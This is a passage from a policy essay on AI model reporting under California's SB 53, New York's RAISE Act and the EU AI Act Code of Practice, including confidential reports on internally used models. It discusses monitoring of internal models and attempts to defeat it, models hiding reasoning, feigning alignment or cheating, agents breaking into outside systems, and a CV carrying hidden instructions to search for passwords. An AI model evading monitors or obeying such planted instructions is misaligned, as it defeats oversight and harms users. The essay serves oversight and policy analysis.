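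*Evaluation Cards* applies a common reporting format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and finds systematic gaps. It also proposes displaying the same information separately for researchers and for other readers, which would suit a regulator and a hospital buyer reading about the same test. Neither California nor New York requires developers to follow STREAM or any similar format. A legislature could easily start with the eight criteria that at least one company already satisfies in full.

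### When publishing the details would help an attacker

Publishing a complete account of a biological test could be dangerous. A good answer to a question about altering a pathogen is partly instructions for doing it, and a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Developers also have reason to withhold details because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test, and because elicitation methods may have commercial value.

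Removing a few words is often enough to hide sensitive details. In one of their sample entries, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the trait and the gene in a question about genetic modification. They also remove the steps of the answer, but state roughly how long the missing text is and that the question ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader learns that the test requires long, technical answers and that this question is of typical difficulty, but not which organism it concerns. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question is much less likely to spoil a test than publishing all of them.

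Redaction works less well when the reader needs the sensitive detail. To trust a low score, for example, an expert may have to know how hard the testers tried to bypass the safeguards. STREAM's remedy is attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which signs a statement confirming that it has seen the evidence and describing what the evidence supports. If the developer includes this statement in the model report, it gets the same credit as if it had published the details. SB 53 is more lenient, because a developer can justify its own redactions without showing the missing text to anyone.

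The value of an attestation depends on what the outside party saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of information a company could give outside evaluators about its internal tests. At the lowest level, the company makes simple assertions, for example about whether its tests produced conflicting results. At the middle level, it describes its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the highest level, it provides full internal reports, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave, and its analysis of how well the safeguards work.

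An outside party with the lowest level of information can do little more than repeat what the company says, while one that has read the transcripts can judge whether the testers made a serious effort. An attestation should therefore state what the outside party examined as well as what it concluded. In the virology example, a government institute could confirm that the developer had repeated the test without safeguards, that the model then scored above the experts, and that the testers had used the best methods the institute knew of. The public would learn that the model could score higher than 62 percent without learning how to make it do so.

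Greater access also increases the chance of a leak. *Expanding External Access* suggests that companies remove sensitive information that isn't central to the results and restrict who can see the riskiest reports. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the outside party can object when the company removes too much.

SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published independent reports on models such as GPT-5.5. It follows a standard that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside assessors. A separate report gives readers a second account of the evidence, which they can't get from a sentence in the developer's document. But SecureBio also created the virology test used in all three of the 2025 reports, and two of its staff helped write STREAM. Few people have this expertise, so the same organisation can help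 write the test, the reporting standard and the outside assessment.

### Late and missing reports

In California and New York, a developer can publish its results at the moment it releases the model. This is early enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model or a rival that wants to run the same test on its own, but too late for an official who might have asked the developer to wait. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. McCaslin and colleagues want reports on these models to forecast performance 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with 3 to 6 months for other models.

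SB 53 allows earlier disclosure. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the act, so a developer can let them test it before publishing anything. The developer could also send the results to officials weeks before release, but the act doesn't require this.

A duty tied to the release date can also rush the work. If the company has already announced the date and testing overruns, staff have less time to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases they had only hours or days. Reed and colleagues cite a 2025 Financial Times article headlined "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time". STREAM requires developers to report how long their staff had to interpret the results, which makes the problem visible. In the standard's example, the tests end on 23 December, the team discusses them from 1 to 15 January, and the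 company releases the model on 25 January. Readers would have good reason to put less trust in a report if the tests had ended the day before release.

Developers could avoid some of the rush by writing much of the report before the final model is ready. By then they can have described the threat, the question format and the grading rules, recorded the experts' scores, and set the thresholds. Only the model's results and their interpretation have to wait. A developer that gives the thresholds to an outside body at that stage will also find it harder to change them after seeing the model's scores.

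A legislature could also separate the two deadlines, with results going to officials two weeks before release and to the public on the day of release. The delay would be hard to justify for every small update, but easier for a model that comes close to the developer's own threshold for biological risk, because officials might act on those results.

Some evidence about a model will always arrive after the developer's report. OpenAI's report showed no difference between o3 and o1, but SecureBio later found that o3 had improved. SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified model, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to correct an old report when later testing changes its meaning. A short correction would take little work and would help anyone who still relies on the original figure.

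Other companies published nothing that outsiders could correct. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers. It listed more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. Reed and colleagues also found that some companies had released no model report for their flagship models. In such cases, readers can't tell whether the company ran no tests or withheld the results.

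The California Legislature noted in the findings of SB 53, which became law that September, that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. New York's amended act contains a similar finding. A large frontier developer that publishes no report now risks a civil penalty in California, and will in New York from January 2027. But both laws require only a summary of the assessments a company did under its own framework, so a company whose framework calls for little biological testing will have little to report.

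## One model, separate documents for separate readers in the European Union

California and New York put most of the information they require into public documents. The European Union's AI Act divides the information it requires among several readers, and the public receives the least.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since August 2025, anyone who places such a model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give a separate set to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Separate annexes of the Act cover the two sets of documentation, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* explains.

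Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws, because it can include threats to fundamental rights as well as mass casualties.

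The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

### Who gets which line of the form

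The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own AI systems). Kolt and colleagues also sorted facts by recipient, but the form often splits a single fact into more and less precise versions.

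| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Intended uses | A description of about 200 words | The same | The same |
| Architecture | About 20 words, plus about 100 on the design | The same | The 20 words only |
| How they get it | On request | Through a request by the AI Office | Without asking |

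The AI Office needs a precise compute figure because legal duties depend on it. An order of magnitude may not show which side of the threshold a model is on. If a company rounds to the nearest power of ten, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would be reported as 10^25, even though it is below the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk.

The AI Office can also check the figure, because the developer tells it how many days each type of chip ran. The form's example is 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chips and 200,000 on its H100s. At peak speeds of about 3.1 × 10^14 and 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, those chips could perform at most

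86,400 × (4 × 10^5 × 3.1 × 10^14 + 2 × 10^5 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 operations.

At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. A company that reported these chip-days and 2.4 × 10^25 operations would be claiming 86 percent of peak speed, and an official should ask how it managed that. (The two figures are separate illustrations on the form, so nobody intended them to match.)

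National authorities can't do this calculation, because they get only a range for the training time, such as one to three months. But they can get the energy used in training to two significant figures. An official who knows roughly how efficient the chips were could turn that into a better estimate of compute than the nearest power of ten. So the rounding protects less than it seems to, and the same would be true of publishing a range under Belfield's proposal.

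Everyone gets the same description of intended uses. The developer can list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. A company that wants to build a recruitment tool might read that the model suits translation and customer support without learning whether the developer considered recruitment.

The general description of the architecture can be as short as "a transformer architecture". A downstream company learns very little from this, since it is true of most large language models. Authorities can get the main design choices and the reasons for them. If the model has systemic risk, the AI Office can also ask for a detailed description. This split is sensible because a company building a product seldom needs the details of the design, and some downstream companies compete with the developer.

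Downstream companies should receive their part of the form without asking, but the AI Office has to state a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only the items that are "strictly necessary" for its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk product whose maker did not develop the underlying model. A developer's customers may therefore hold more of the form than its regulator does. Requiring the AI Office to justify its requests reduces the risk of leaks, but it also makes it hard for officials to compare many forms and notice an unusual one.

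### What a recruitment company would still have to ask

Suppose a small company builds a tool that ranks job applicants using another developer's model. Recruitment counts as high-risk under the Act, and the duties for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The company needs to know whether the model handles Polish CVs as accurately as French ones, whether it treats men and women alike, and how often it invents qualifications.

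The company can answer few of these questions from the form. It gets what it needs to connect the model to its product: the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the hardware and software required, the type of licence and the acceptable use policy. It also gets a general account of how the developer cleaned the training data. But the languages and regions that the data covers, and the developer's methods for detecting bias, are marked for the authorities only. The form has no item for test results, error rates or known weaknesses.

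A downstream company can ask the developer for additional information, which the Code requires the developer to supply if the company needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, but can still protect its trade secrets. This right helps most when a company already knows what to ask. A start-up with ten employees, for example, may not know to request error rates by language, as a bank with a team of AI specialists would.

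The company can also test the model itself, and for some questions it should. It would learn more about its product from a trial on 1,000 of its own anonymised CVs than from the developer's general benchmarks. But testing won't show how the developer looked for bias in the training data, and it is a poor way to find rare failures. If the model invents a qualification once in 2,000 CVs, a trial of 1,000 has about a 61 percent chance of missing the problem (0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61). The developer may have seen the same problem many times in other customers' complaints.

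The Transparency Chapter cites no study of what downstream companies need. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that accuracy scores, which the form omits, would help, but its participants were individuals making small bets, not companies with lawyers and engineers. The AI Office now has a reporting channel for downstream companies and could use their complaints to find out which missing items matter most. In the meantime, adding known limitations and the main languages of the training data to the downstream column would take developers little work, because they should already have both.

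### What the AI Office gets before a release

Developers of models with systemic risk must give the AI Office two further documents without a specific request. One is a safety framework, much like those required in California, and the other is a model report, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules.

In the framework, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Officials should therefore have the full text about a week before release,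 while officials in California may never see the passages that a company redacts.

The company must also review its framework at least once a year and identify any failures to follow it. The review would be useful to an enforcer, but the chapter requires the company to send only the framework and its updates, so officials may have to ask for the review.

In the Model Report, the company must justify its decision to release the model. It must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how large a safety margin it has allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators or anyone else influenced it.

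The supporting evidence in an EU Model Report is more detailed than in any of the public reports that Reed and colleagues compared with the STREAM standard. The report must explain how the company elicited the model's abilities, how it scored the tests and, where applicable, how the results compare with human performance. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

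Five samples will reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If a share q of the model's answers has some defect, such as a refusal that the grader counted as inability, the chance that at least one of n random samples shows it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With five samples, an official has a 67 percent chance of seeing a defect at least once if it affects one answer in five, but only a 23 percent chance if it affects one in twenty. The official would need 59 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer defect. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, so five are enough for a first look as long as someone there follows up.

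The report also covers safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why the company used none. It has to describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, including for developing other models.

Officials get this evidence too late to influence most releases. The company can deliver the report on the day it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can deliver the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Officials then read on release day why the company thinks the model is safe, but may wait three weeks for the test results. Reversing the order would make more sense, since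 the test results exist before anyone can properly write the justification.

### When the company has to update the report

The Code is much stricter than SB 53 about keeping reports current. A company has to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for release. Examples include a serious incident with a similar model, a new tool that makes the model more capable, and a better testing method. If SecureBio's later test of o3 had cast doubt on OpenAI's conclusion about biological risk, a rule like this would have required an updated report.

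When the company itself decides to change a model in a way that calls for an update, such as giving it a powerful new tool, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before it makes the change available. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this for a model if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as one already assessed. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why, so officials don't have to compare two long documents line by line.

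### What the public gets

The public may get no safety report. Under the Code, a company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company makes the initial judgment about whether publication is necessary. It can remove details if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to summarise a Model Report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The Code sets no date for publication.

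California's SB 53 already requires the largest American developers to publish, so the condition matters more for a European or Chinese company that the law doesn't cover, or for any developer whose model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

In an invented example, a developer claims its model poses an acceptable risk of enabling cyberattacks. The model completed 41 of 100 simulated attacks with its safeguards off, and the company's next risk tier starts at 50 percent.

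| Reader | What the reader sees | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The score, the tier, the safety margin, sample outputs, and the conditions that would overturn the conclusion | Challenge the reasoning, ask for more samples or test the model |
| Downstream company | A ban on hacking in the acceptable use policy, and the intended uses | Follow the policy, or ask a specific question and wait up to 14 days |
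| Public | Perhaps a statement that the model is below the company's threshold and that safeguards are in place | Compare it with other companies' statements, or find evidence against it |

An official with some statistical training would notice that the 95 percent interval for the score runs from about 31 to 51 percent, so the model may already have reached the next tier. The Code requires the safety margin to allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to get the model's best performance. The official could reasonably argue that a nine-point margin is too small, while someone who read only the public statement would have no reason to question it.

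The claim also matters to the recruitment company. A CV can contain hidden instructions for the model to search the client's computers for passwords, and the company would want to know how often the model follows such instructions. No item on the form covers this, and a high-level summary probably wouldn't either.

### Who signed, and the first requests

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the Code came out in July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both still have to obey the Act. A company that doesn't sign has more freedom over the form of its documents, but the AI Office then has to work out whether an unfamiliar format contains the same information.

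The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, or 3 percent of turnover, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

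The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and each must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

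The training summary is the main document that the Act itself requires every developer to publish, yet more than 30 companies had not produced one. Some may have only older models, for which the deadline has not passed. The missing summaries were easy to spot because they should have been public, whereas nobody outside the AI Office can count missing Model Reports.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

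Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it covers models on the market and the agents were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading suits the Commission, and a court may not accept it. Even if a court does, a model in testing may not have a Model Report yet, because the report isn't due until the day of release. Officials would then have to investigate the escape without the document that best describes the model.

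On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She described information requests as the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible.

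### Should the detail stay confidential?

Security is the best reason to keep the full reports from the public. A Model Report describes the limits of a company's safeguards and its defences against theft, and publishing either would help an attacker. The report may also describe a new training method that makes models much more capable. Officials need to know about such a method because other developers may soon find it, but publishing it would help those developers find it sooner.

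Companies may also be more candid in confidential reports. After California's case against OpenAI, a company's lawyers have more reason to cut an embarrassing finding from a public report than from a confidential one.

But the AI Office enforces the rules as well as reading the reports, which weakens this argument. Cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is a reasonable view for a commissioner, but a company that takes it seriously will hesitate to describe its model as dangerous, even in private. Confidentiality protects the company from rivals, attackers and plaintiffs, but not from the regulator. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer probably does more than confidentiality to keep companies honest in these reports.

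The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't correct mistakes. Reed and colleagues could supply the human scores missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro report only because that report was public. If a confidential report contains a similar omission, the AI Office has to notice it without outside help.

Whether the AI Office can do this depends on its staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff, but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They also wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and pointed to estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

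The AI Office's workload depends on how many companies must report. Suppose ten companies each send four new or updated reports a year, and three specialists need two weeks to examine each one properly. That would take 240 person-weeks, or roughly the full-time work of five or six people. With a hundred companies, the AI Office would need more than fifty people to read the reports, without counting the work of testing models or investigating incidents. The Commission could prevent this by following the drafters' recommendation to raise the threshold as the technology advances.

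Since then, the AI Office has gained a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also recommended. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. Officials could use these environments to repeat a test, which they can't do with a published summary.

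None of this justifies making the public summary conditional. The Commission has already learned of incidents from the press rather than from the companies, and journalists can expose a flawed risk assessment only if they know what the company claimed. The Code could keep Model Reports confidential and still require a short public version of each on the day of release, with the score, the threshold and the margin of error wherever publishing them is safe. In the cyber example, those three numbers would let an outsider ask whether nine points are a sufficient margin, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them about how to use the model.

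## Confidential reports on models used inside the company

A model report is due when a company releases a model, but by then the company's own staff may have used it for months. Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and test other models, and some of these models are never released.

Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners but did not plan to make it generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. SB 53 requires a model report when a company makes a model available to third parties, so Anthropic did not have to publish one during the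 six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

A model used inside the company can also do damage that a public one can't. It may have access to model weights, safety tests and the code that trains the next model, and staff may use versions that lack the usual refusals. Outsiders may never have tested the model. The gap between internal and public models could grow, because a company may not want to release a model that would speed up its competitors' research. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

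### What companies must send, and when

California and New York both require large frontier developers to send a state office regular, confidential summaries about internal use of their models. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The EU's Code of Practice covers internal use in the Model Report instead.

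| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | How the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, or another reasonable schedule agreed with DIGIT | With the Model Report, around release, and in later updates |
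| Access | Staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff, and other government bodies if DIGIT chooses | The AI Office |

The department's guidance sets the New York deadline, according to a National Law Review guide to the RAISE Act. The deadline allows a long delay. A company that starts using a model on 1 January could wait 119 days before reporting on it. If the deadline had applied to Mythos Preview, the summary for the first quarter would have been due on 30 April, 65 days after internal use began and 23 days after the public announcement.

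A company may also have little to report. As with public model reports, both states ask only for a summary of the assessments the company makes under its own safety framework. If the framework calls for one assessment of internal use a year, the company might have nothing new to summarise for the other three quarters.

The EU Code has more substantive requirements, but it also has a gap. It defines "use" to include the company's own use, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk, and requires protection against insiders and against models that try to copy or sabotage themselves or other systems. But the Model Report is due around the time of release, and the AI Act doesn't specify whether its duties cover models that a company only uses internally. A company that used its best model only for its own research could therefore argue that it had no duties to the AI Office.

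An earlier version of California's SB 53 required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final act also exempts the summaries from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The Legislature explained that the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

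That is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a weakness in a company's monitoring, but not the fact that the company filed a summary, since disclosing that would not help an attacker.

### Which facts should go to whom

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research propose a list of facts that companies should disclose about their internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For most of these facts, they recommend a general public account and a fuller version for regulators or trusted third parties, but they leave the exact split to companies until the risks of disclosure are clearer.

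Under one definition, a model is internally deployed if it does work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This definition is useful because a public chatbot becomes much more dangerous when a company lets it change the code that trains its successor.

**Capabilities.** One item to report is the share of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run trained models) that goes to internally deployed models. A rising share may mean the company is automating more of its research, so an official could use it to decide whether to prepare for the next model sooner. Publishing the figure could reveal the company's strategy and push competitors to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish a normalised or general figure where possible. If a figure can't safely be summarised, the company would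 give it to the regulator, or to third parties under a confidentiality agreement.

Developers should report the total amount of computing along with the share, because the share can stay at 30 percent while the total triples. The share also needs a clearer definition. Charnock and colleagues contrast internally deployed models with public ones when they explain this measure, but their definition allows a model to be both. Governor Newsom's proposal that developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development would avoid both problems if it required an absolute amount.

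Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose the proportion of changes to their frontier models' training process that a human expert reviews, and how the reviews are done. An official could use this to decide whether to question the company about its oversight. A low figure could bring bad publicity or regulatory scrutiny, and a detailed account could reveal how the company works. Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing the proportion and the general method, but think a fuller version, including the defects reviewers found, might belong in a private summary to regulators.

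A percentage alone can mislead here too. Suppose experts review 97 percent of 12,000 changes in one quarter and 98 percent of 30,000 in the next. The percentage reviewed has risen, but so has the number of unreviewed changes, from 360 to 600. A single bad change may be enough to corrupt a model.

**Safety mitigations.** A company may claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. To decide whether to believe this or ask for an outside test, an official needs to know whether the company has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and what happened. The details could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model that read them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only a general or redacted account and sending the sensitive documents to trusted third parties through secure channels.

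Outside testing can find problems that the company missed. David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Even an honest summary of the monitoring, written by Anthropic before his visit, could have given an official too much confidence in it.

Knowing how many people have access to an internal model, and how senior they are, can help an official judge the risk from insiders and decide whether to ask for tighter limits. It also indicates how few people control a powerful system. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a general summary, and give regulators and trusted third parties the details of which employees have access. This is one of the easier places to separate public from confidential information, because a list of those employees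 would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service but of little use to most other readers.

If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four facts:

- which worrying behaviours the company looks for in its models, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safety mitigations are in place
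- how much of the training process human experts review

They chose these partly because they expect them to put little burden on companies. The selection is sensible for a new duty, but it leaves out the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards. Without those results, an official would know that a company had a monitoring system but not whether it worked.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find it hard to verify such reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead. They point out that regulators can use a company's published safety framework as a written record if the company's claims later turn out to be false. This argument is weaker for a confidential summary, because hardly anyone can compare it with facts that emerge later. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so it probably covers the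 summaries too, but it can be enforced only if someone notices that a statement is misleading.

They also recognise that a company required to disclose unfavourable findings may stop looking for them, even if only the regulator would see them.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote a standard that companies could use for all three sets of rules. It asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's use of a model is acceptably safe. They want the argument to cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with them. Either threat could lead to sabotage of the company's research, a catastrophic attack or the theft of the model's weights.

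For each threat, the company considers whether the model or person has the means, the motive and the opportunity to do harm. The standard lists many indicators, including these:

| | A model acting on its own | An employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on software and AI research tasks, and its ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do |
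| Motive | Its behaviour when it appears to be unwatched, and cases where it cheated on a task | Background checks and records of security violations |
| Opportunity | What it can change without review, and how much planted misbehaviour the monitoring catches | How many people have each level of access, and whether the company logs their use |

Because harm requires all three, the argument has a simple structure:

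probability of harm = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given both).

Suppose, for illustration, that a company estimates a one in ten chance that a model has the means to cause harm, a one in ten chance that it has the motive, and a one in ten chance that it can get past the monitoring. The chance of all three is one in a thousand. If the next model certainly has the means, the chance rises to one in a hundred. If its new abilities also let it get past the monitoring half the time, the chance is one in twenty, even though its motives haven't changed. An official should therefore be wary of a summary that updates the capability scores but repeats last quarter's conclusions about monitoring.

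Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when the company regularly tests its controls, but a model that outperforms people at cybersecurity may find weaknesses in them. They think safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run, but motive is the hardest of the three to measure because models sometimes pretend to be aligned. They would therefore require evidence on all three, so that one failed argument doesn't invalidate the whole case.

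The standard requires a company to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This is practical, because no company could prove that internal use is free of risk. But the baseline rises with each release, so small increases can add up, as they can when a company compares a model's test scores only with those of its predecessors. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the total risk as well as the increase.

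The standard improves on the law mainly in its timing. If a company has no safety case, or a change invalidates the one it has, it must send a new or updated one within 14 days. It must also report quarterly, in case many small changes add up. For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, when the information could still have influenced how Anthropic used the model.

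Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have companies report new kinds of sensitive work even when the old safety case still covers them. This would close a possible loophole in the standard, which requires only baseline reporting for a system that poses no higher risk than the company's public models. A company could decide that letting a public model edit its training code didn't count as higher risk, and nobody outside the company would learn of the change.

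The institute's standard is clearer about confidentiality. Companies send evidence about insiders to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a description of staff vetting could show a malicious employee how to avoid it. Evidence about misbehaving models is more suitable for a public summary. Companies must also give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out.

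Delaney and colleagues describe the state laws as requiring reports on safeguards and remaining risks, which somewhat overstates what the laws require. They acknowledge that the laws leave companies wide discretion, and they offer the standard as good practice beyond the legal minimum.

### Two summaries of the same quarter

Imagine a company that has used an unreleased model since January and sends California this summary in April:

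> During the quarter, we assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models under our published framework. We concluded that our mitigations remain appropriate. We will continue to monitor developments.

A three-sentence summary that tells officials a company has made an assessment, but not what it found, arguably meets the letter of SB 53 if it arrives on time. The act doesn't define how much a summary must contain, so the attorney general would find this one as hard to challenge as an empty framework, and the company could send the same text every quarter.

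A useful summary could still fit on a page. All the figures below are invented.

| Subject | What the company reports | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | In use since 12 January, with no release planned before July | Arrange an outside test before July |
| Abilities | Solved 34 of 50 hacking tasks, compared with 19 for the company's best public model | Tell a cybersecurity agency to prepare for a more capable model |
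| Work | Writes and runs training code, but can't approve its own changes | Ask who can change that restriction |
| Human review | Experts reviewed 18,400 of 20,000 changes, compared with 11,640 of 12,000 last quarter | Ask why unreviewed changes rose from 360 to 1,600 |
| Monitoring | Caught 45 of 50 planted attempts at misbehaviour | Ask what the five missed attempts had in common |
| Worrying behaviour | Three attempts to use systems without permission, none successful | Check whether any of them needed a separate incident report |
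| Conclusion | Risk acceptable, because monitoring and human review would catch serious sabotage | Compare this claim with the two rows above that bear on it |
| Strongest objection | The planted attempts came from an older, less capable model | Ask for a new test with the current model |

The page doesn't mention how the monitoring works, which employees have access or how the company trained the model. Details about insiders would go in the annex that Delaney and colleagues recommend. An attacker who stole the page wouldn't learn how to make the monitoring fail, but would learn that it sometimes does, which is a reason to keep the page confidential.

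The figures are also detailed enough for readers to challenge claims based on them. The 30-percentage-point gap on the hacking tasks has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the new model is very probably better, though perhaps not by much. The monitoring test is less informative, because five misses in 50 attempts are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent. A claim that monitoring would catch serious sabotage therefore needs more support.

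Most of this should cost the company little, because it needs the same figures to manage the model. If it doesn't know how many changes to its training code went unreviewed, the regulator should want to know about that gap. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to build an inventory of its internal models, but they have not estimated it.

### Whether anyone will read them

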